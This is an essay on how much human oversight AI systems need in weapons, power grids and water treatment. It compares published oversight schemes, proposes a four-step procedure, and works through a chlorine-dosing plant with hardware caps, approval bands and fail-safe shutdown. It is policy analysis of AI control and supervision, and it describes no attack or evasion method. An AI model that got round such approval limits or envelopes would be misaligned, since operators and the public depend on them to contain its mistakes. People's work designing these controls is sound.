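In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 the next month and 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon,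 2026) reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route. The Pentagon could well buy many of its cheap, quickly changing drones through that route.

Repeated trials of human supervision need many operators and many test errors, and the proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget would make them even harder to run. The armed services can run their own trials, but a service that badly wants a weapon has a reason to accept weak results.

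By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to two members of Congress in a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They pointed out that when a report is classified or restricted, the law also requires an unrestricted version for Congress.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate whether officials followed Directive 3000.09 and how often they waived its reviews. The defense secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, but the law then requires notice to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

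Congress can question officials in closed hearings and withhold money. It could also require the Pentagon to publish how many autonomous weapons its reviewers approved, rejected or exempted each year, and what share of test errors operators caught. Those totals would reveal little about any weapon's design, and they would be more credible if an independent office could compare them with the original records, such as the target-selection data that the Senate committee's draft would require weapons to store. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December, and the final law will determine whether the Pentagon has to keep those records. Without them, an inspector general investigating a mistaken strike would have to rely heavily on the crew's memory.

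## Which rule suits which system

A government that knows how well supervisors catch errors, how much time they have, how bad the harm could be and who can inspect still has to choose a rule for each system. Two published schemes for making that choice agree about routine tasks but not about urgent ones.

### Two schemes for matching oversight to risk

Sharma and Pursiainen divide infrastructure tasks among four modes of oversight.

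| Mode | Tasks it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Routine running; stabilising equipment within milliseconds | People are too slow to act |
| Human on the loop | Maintenance forecasts; steady operation | A person can take over if the AI misreads a physical fault |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network | A mistake could do major physical, social or environmental harm |
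| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Someone accountable must make political, legal and ethical trade-offs |

They would also consider the complexity of the task, legal and ethical duties, and how much information an operator can absorb. One operator may need to switch between modes or use several at once. For example, a power company might supervise its inspection robots on an ordinary day and switch to human command during a large outage.

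Sharma and Pursiainen don't rank these factors or define a "high-consequence" decision. Stopping a chain of power failures is both urgent and high-consequence, and they would automate it if the safeguards are good enough, but they don't say how good the safeguards must be. For transport, they recommend human approval or command in emergencies. This is sensible for rerouting trains after an accident, but not for braking.

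Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a more general scheme that scores a system on two scales, influence and consequence. Influence is how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence. Consequence depends on how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be, and whether anyone would notice the error before it did harm. A bank's loan-approval model scores high on both, so a loan officer should make the final decision. A clinic's appointment scheduler has medium influence and low consequence, so it can run under supervision. Between these extremes, a person approves the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

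The influence scale is useful because it can rate the same software differently depending on where it is used. A program that recommends closing a valve has less influence in a control room with its own pressure gauges than in one without them. But the scheme assigns medium risk to both approval and supervision, so it cannot be used to choose between the two in medium-risk cases.

The scheme also doesn't account for how quickly a system must act. A relay that disconnects a faulty power line has high influence and high consequence, so it could only advise a person, and the line would burn while the person decided. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept a similar result for self-driving cars, where they want a person to confirm or command manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision. Sharma and Pursiainen, by contrast, would automate a task that people are too slow to perform.

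The two schemes also use "human in command" to mean different things. Neither scheme prohibits anything outright, and neither paper tests its scheme against real accident records.

### Putting the four questions in order

The procedure below combines the questions about supervisors, time, harm and inspection. No government or standards body has adopted it. It applies to one function at a time, such as opening breakers, rather than to a whole product or sector.

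1. Can someone contain, repair and pay for the worst mistake the system could plausibly make? If so, rely on monitoring.
2. If not, can people set limits in advance that make the worst remaining mistake tolerable, and enforce them with something independent of the AI? If so, let the system act inside that envelope, and let a person override it where there is time.
3. If limits are not enough, or the system needs to act outside them, can the action wait for a person, and have trials shown that this person catches enough of the mistakes? If so, require approval of each action.
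4. If not, prohibit autonomous action. The AI gets no means of carrying out the action, and a person who wants it done must start it by another route.

Someone independent of the operator must also be able to check that the operator follows the rule. If nobody can, the government should go on to the next question or choose a limit that leaves physical evidence, such as a smaller pump.

The order of the questions is a value judgment. Asking about the worst mistake before the benefits can hold back a system that would prevent many small accidents but might cause one large one. Someone who wanted to minimise total deaths would start by comparing the AI's record with that of the people who now do the job. Asking about limits before approval also assumes that the approver is there mainly to catch mistakes. Human Rights Watch, which wants a person to decide on each killing out of respect for the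 victim, would ask about approval first. What counts as "tolerable" or "enough" is a political choice too, and a legislature would have to put numbers on both.

### Eight functions

| Function | Worst plausible mistake | Do preset limits contain it? | Can it wait for a person? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Millions of deaths | No | Usually | Prohibit autonomous action |
| Attacks on people | Killing civilians or soldiers who have surrendered | No | Often | Approval; prohibit if nobody can review in time |
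| Missile interception | Shooting down an aircraft with people on board | Mostly, during an attack | Rarely | Envelope with override |
| AI target recommendations | A strike on a school | No | Usually | Approval |
| Grid fault protection | Disconnecting healthy lines | Mostly | No | Envelope |
| Restoration after a blackout | A second collapse | Partly | Yes | Approval |
| Chemical dosing at a water plant | Poisoned or undisinfected water | Yes, within a range | Yes | Envelope; approval outside it |
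| Maintenance forecasts | A missed fault or a wasted repair | Not needed | Yes | Monitoring |

A **nuclear launch** decision can usually wait for a person to review it, but no trial could show that the person catches enough mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that officers would approve fewer than one in a thousand false launch proposals, a government would need about 3,000 realistic tests with no wrong approvals, and the officers would soon learn that the proposals were drills. AI should therefore have no connection to the launch system. AI that warns of attacks needs a separate rule, which should include checking its warnings against sensors it does not use.

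**Attacks on people** need more than limits such as a fence or a timer, which reduce the number of people at risk without showing which of them are soldiers. A drone operator can often look at the person and decide, so the drone should wait for approval of each attack and attack no one if jamming cuts the link. This rule has the same effect as the ICRC's proposed ban, since a weapon that waits for approval of each attack is not autonomous.

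An envelope suits **missile interception** during an attack, but shots at aircraft that may have people on board still need approval if there is time. In a quiet week, nearly everything near the base may be a civilian aircraft, so the gun should need approval for each shot or stay switched off.

**Target recommendation** software in effect chooses the targets if staff approve its recommendations quickly and have no other source of information. Its influence is then high on Kandikatla and Radeljić's scale, even though its output may look like advice that only needs monitoring. The approver therefore needs independent information and a manageable workload, like any other supervisor.

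**Grid fault protection** already works within limits that engineers set in advance through the relay settings. Changing those settings is a separate function. An engineer could take a week to study a new setting proposed by an AI, so requiring human approval would have little downside.

**Restoration after a blackout** needs approval because the grid is in an unfamiliar state, and limits written for normal operation may not fit. Sharma and Pursiainen reach the same conclusion. The AI could still pause a switching sequence without approval, since a pause is usually safer than a wrong step.

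**Maintenance forecasts** need only monitoring as long as the software can read data but not control equipment. CISA's guidance gives an invented example in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early, and it includes a statistical check to detect unusual forecasts. If the utility later let the software take generators out of service, monitoring alone would no longer be enough.

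One site can need several of these rules at once. An air base might let its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, require human approval before a patrol drone attacks an intruder, and only monitor the program that orders spare parts. If one AI does all three jobs, the base should give it a separate account for each, so that it cannot fire weapons using the account for ordering parts.

### An AI agent that changes the chlorine dose

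In February 2021, a command on a control-room computer in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and quickly reversed it. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI later could not confirm that anyone had broken in. According to CyOTE (2025), a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment, the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels. Plant officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. No AI was involved, but an AI agent with the same access could send such a command.

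Suppose a plant treats 10 million litres of water a day and normally adds 2 ppm of chlorine from a solution with a strength of 125,000 ppm. The Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2007) include a formula for the pump rate, which in metric units gives

$$\frac{\text{water flow} \times \text{dose}}{\text{solution strength}} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 2}{125{,}000} = 160\ \text{litres a day}$$

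The engineers could then divide the possible doses into bands. The numbers are illustrative, though the cap matches the US limit on chlorine in drinking water, a yearly average of 4 ppm.

| Chlorine dose | Pump rate | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 ppm | Under 120 litres a day | An operator must approve |
| 1.5 to 2.5 ppm | 120 to 200 litres a day | The AI may act alone, in small steps |
| 2.5 to 4 ppm | 200 to 320 litres a day | An operator must approve |
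| Above 4 ppm | Over 320 litres a day | The pump cannot deliver it |

Under the **hardware cap**, the plant buys a pump that cannot deliver more than 320 litres a day, whatever command the AI or an intruder sends. CISA, FBI, EPA and NSA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) recommends physical protections of this kind, including pump size and valve gearing, and describes them as especially useful for small plants with few cybersecurity staff.

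A small pump should also have a separate controller, with its own flow meter, that slows the pump as the flow of water falls. Otherwise, if the flow halves at night while the pump runs at full speed, the dose doubles to 8 ppm. Wisconsin's rules, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, require feed rates to be proportional to flow. Solution can also siphon through a pump into the pipe, so Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35* requires a safeguard such as an anti-siphon device.

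The tank that supplies the pump sets another limit. An Idaho rule, *Section 58 01 08 531*, defines a "day tank" as one that holds no more than a 30-hour supply, which here would be 200 litres. At full speed, the pump would empty it in 15 hours, after which the water would get no chlorine and dangerous germs could get through. The cap and the tank prevent only an overdose, so the plant also needs an independent chlorine analyser that raises an alarm when the level is too high or too low.

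**Approval outside the range.** After a storm, the river turns muddy and the AI proposes 3 ppm. The operator sees the proposal beside readings from instruments the AI cannot alter, and has 20 minutes to approve or refuse it. Such requests should be rare. If the AI makes more than, say, five in a shift, either the river or the AI has changed in a way the engineers did not plan for, and an ordinary controller should take over.

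If nobody answers, the AI never treats that as approval. It keeps the dose at or below 2.5 ppm, and after 20 minutes the alarm goes to a second operator. If the analyser shows that the water is no longer safe, the plant shuts down automatically and the town uses stored water. A reservoir holding 5 million litres would last about twelve hours, which is enough time for someone to drive to the plant. A person has to restart the plant.

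Most of this fallback comes from existing rules for plants that run without staff on site. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by officials from ten American states and Ontario, call for automatic shutdown on every major alarm and forbid automatic restart. A certified operator must always be on standby within a reasonable distance and must visit the plant at least once a day. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* makes similar duties binding and allows unattended operation only if the town has enough stored water to last while staff respond to a problem. These rules predate AI agents, so they show that the fallback is practical but not that an AI should be given the middle band.

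The plant's log records each sensor reading, proposal, approval and command, and how long the operator took. The plant also measures how much solution leaves the tank. If the log shows that the pump delivered 160 litres yesterday but the tank lost 220, either the log is wrong or the pump is faulty, and an inspector can discover this without understanding the AI.

A cautious utility might at first require human approval for every change, including those in the middle band. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which would favour this approach.

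### Releasing control gradually

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, cars, energy and banking. An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start, after which the companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Clients typically imagined an operator pressing one button to send the vehicle on a mission. The consultant would break that vision into about 250 parts and take each one seriously.

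The same consultant described engineers who gave a 5-million-dollar vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, it went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. The engineers lost little because they had kept this independent safeguard when they increased the vehicle's autonomy.

Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that an AI's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and supervise it. In their view, giving an AI too much authority is dangerous, while giving it too little wastes money on safeguards that its limited role does not need. The hypothesis still needs an independent test, because it came from the same interviews that support it, and most of those concerned software development rather than physical equipment.

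At the water plant, the AI could begin by recommending doses while an ordinary controller sets them. An operator could then approve each change for six months, which is also the minimum trial period in the Great Lakes standards. If the record is good, the AI could act alone between 1.8 and 2.2 ppm, and later across the whole middle band.

Six months without a dangerous proposal is good evidence for letting the AI act behind a hardware cap, but not for removing the cap. If the AI proposes 50 changes a day, the trial covers about 9,100 proposals. If none is dangerous, the utility can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 3,000 proposals would be dangerous. At 50 a day, that could still mean one dangerous command every two months.

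Control should also return to people when conditions change. A software update, a new water source or a cut in night staff can make earlier evidence about the AI misleading, and CISA warns that models can become less accurate as new data differ from their training data. The utility should decide beforehand which events will again require a person to approve every change the AI proposes, because managers will be reluctant to give up the savings later.

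Some systems' software changes before anyone can collect enough evidence that it is reliable. A car-software architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed aims for fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or three years for a fleet of 100,000 cars each driven 1,000 hours a year. The architect said that, except for very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all" yet, and plans to gather evidence over four or five software releases instead of judging each one alone.

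In military use, good results against one enemy may not hold against another that uses different decoys. War can also loosen control for reasons unrelated to evidence. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do, but expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

### Cases that would still divide people

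Suppose an army under attack at night wants a gun to fire by itself for ten minutes at anyone who enters a fenced minefield where nobody has seen a civilian for weeks. The ICRC would forbid this because the gun targets people. American officials could approve it, but they would have to review it first, because their exemption from review for defensive weapons covers only attacks on equipment. Better data on civilians would not settle the disagreement, because the gun might still shoot a soldier who was trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch would object even if the gun never shot a surrendering soldier.

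A munition that hunts radars beyond radio range is a closer case. If it searches a small patch of open desert for 15 minutes, preset limits contain most of the danger, and the procedure would allow it. The Pentagon might approve it too. The ICRC also accepts radars as targets, but it wants a supervisor who can intervene, which a time limit doesn't provide. If the munition searched a city for an hour, the ICRC's position would be much stronger.

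In civilian infrastructure, the hardest case is an AI that works better alone. Suppose that in simulator trials, an AI restoring a power grid causes a second collapse in one of 200 attempts. When an operator must approve each step, the rate rises to one in 100, because tired operators refuse correct steps. Engineers working without AI cause a second collapse in one of 50 attempts.

If preset limits cannot contain the danger and the approver makes things worse, the procedure forbids the AI to switch anything and leaves the job to the engineers, even though their rate of collapse is higher. Someone who counted only the expected harm would let the AI work alone. Supporters of the EU's approach might let it act while a person watches and can stop it, though the trials would have to show that this person doesn't cause the same delays as the approver. People who still prefer the engineers could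 argue that a simulator leaves out the surprises of a real blackout. That is a good reason to doubt a small difference in collapse rates, but a weaker one if the AI does four times better across many kinds of simulated failure.

Some small towns cannot afford to staff a water plant at night. Suppose a town of 2,000 people has one water operator, who sleeps at night. Supporters of strict rules before deployment would keep the AI switched off until morning and leave the dose to an ordinary controller. Supporters of monitoring would answer that an AI can respond if the river changes overnight, while an ordinary controller may not. The town could let the AI act at night only within the middle band and shut the plant down if the dose needs to go outside it. But that requires a reservoir large enough to last until the operator arrives, which the town may not be able to afford either.
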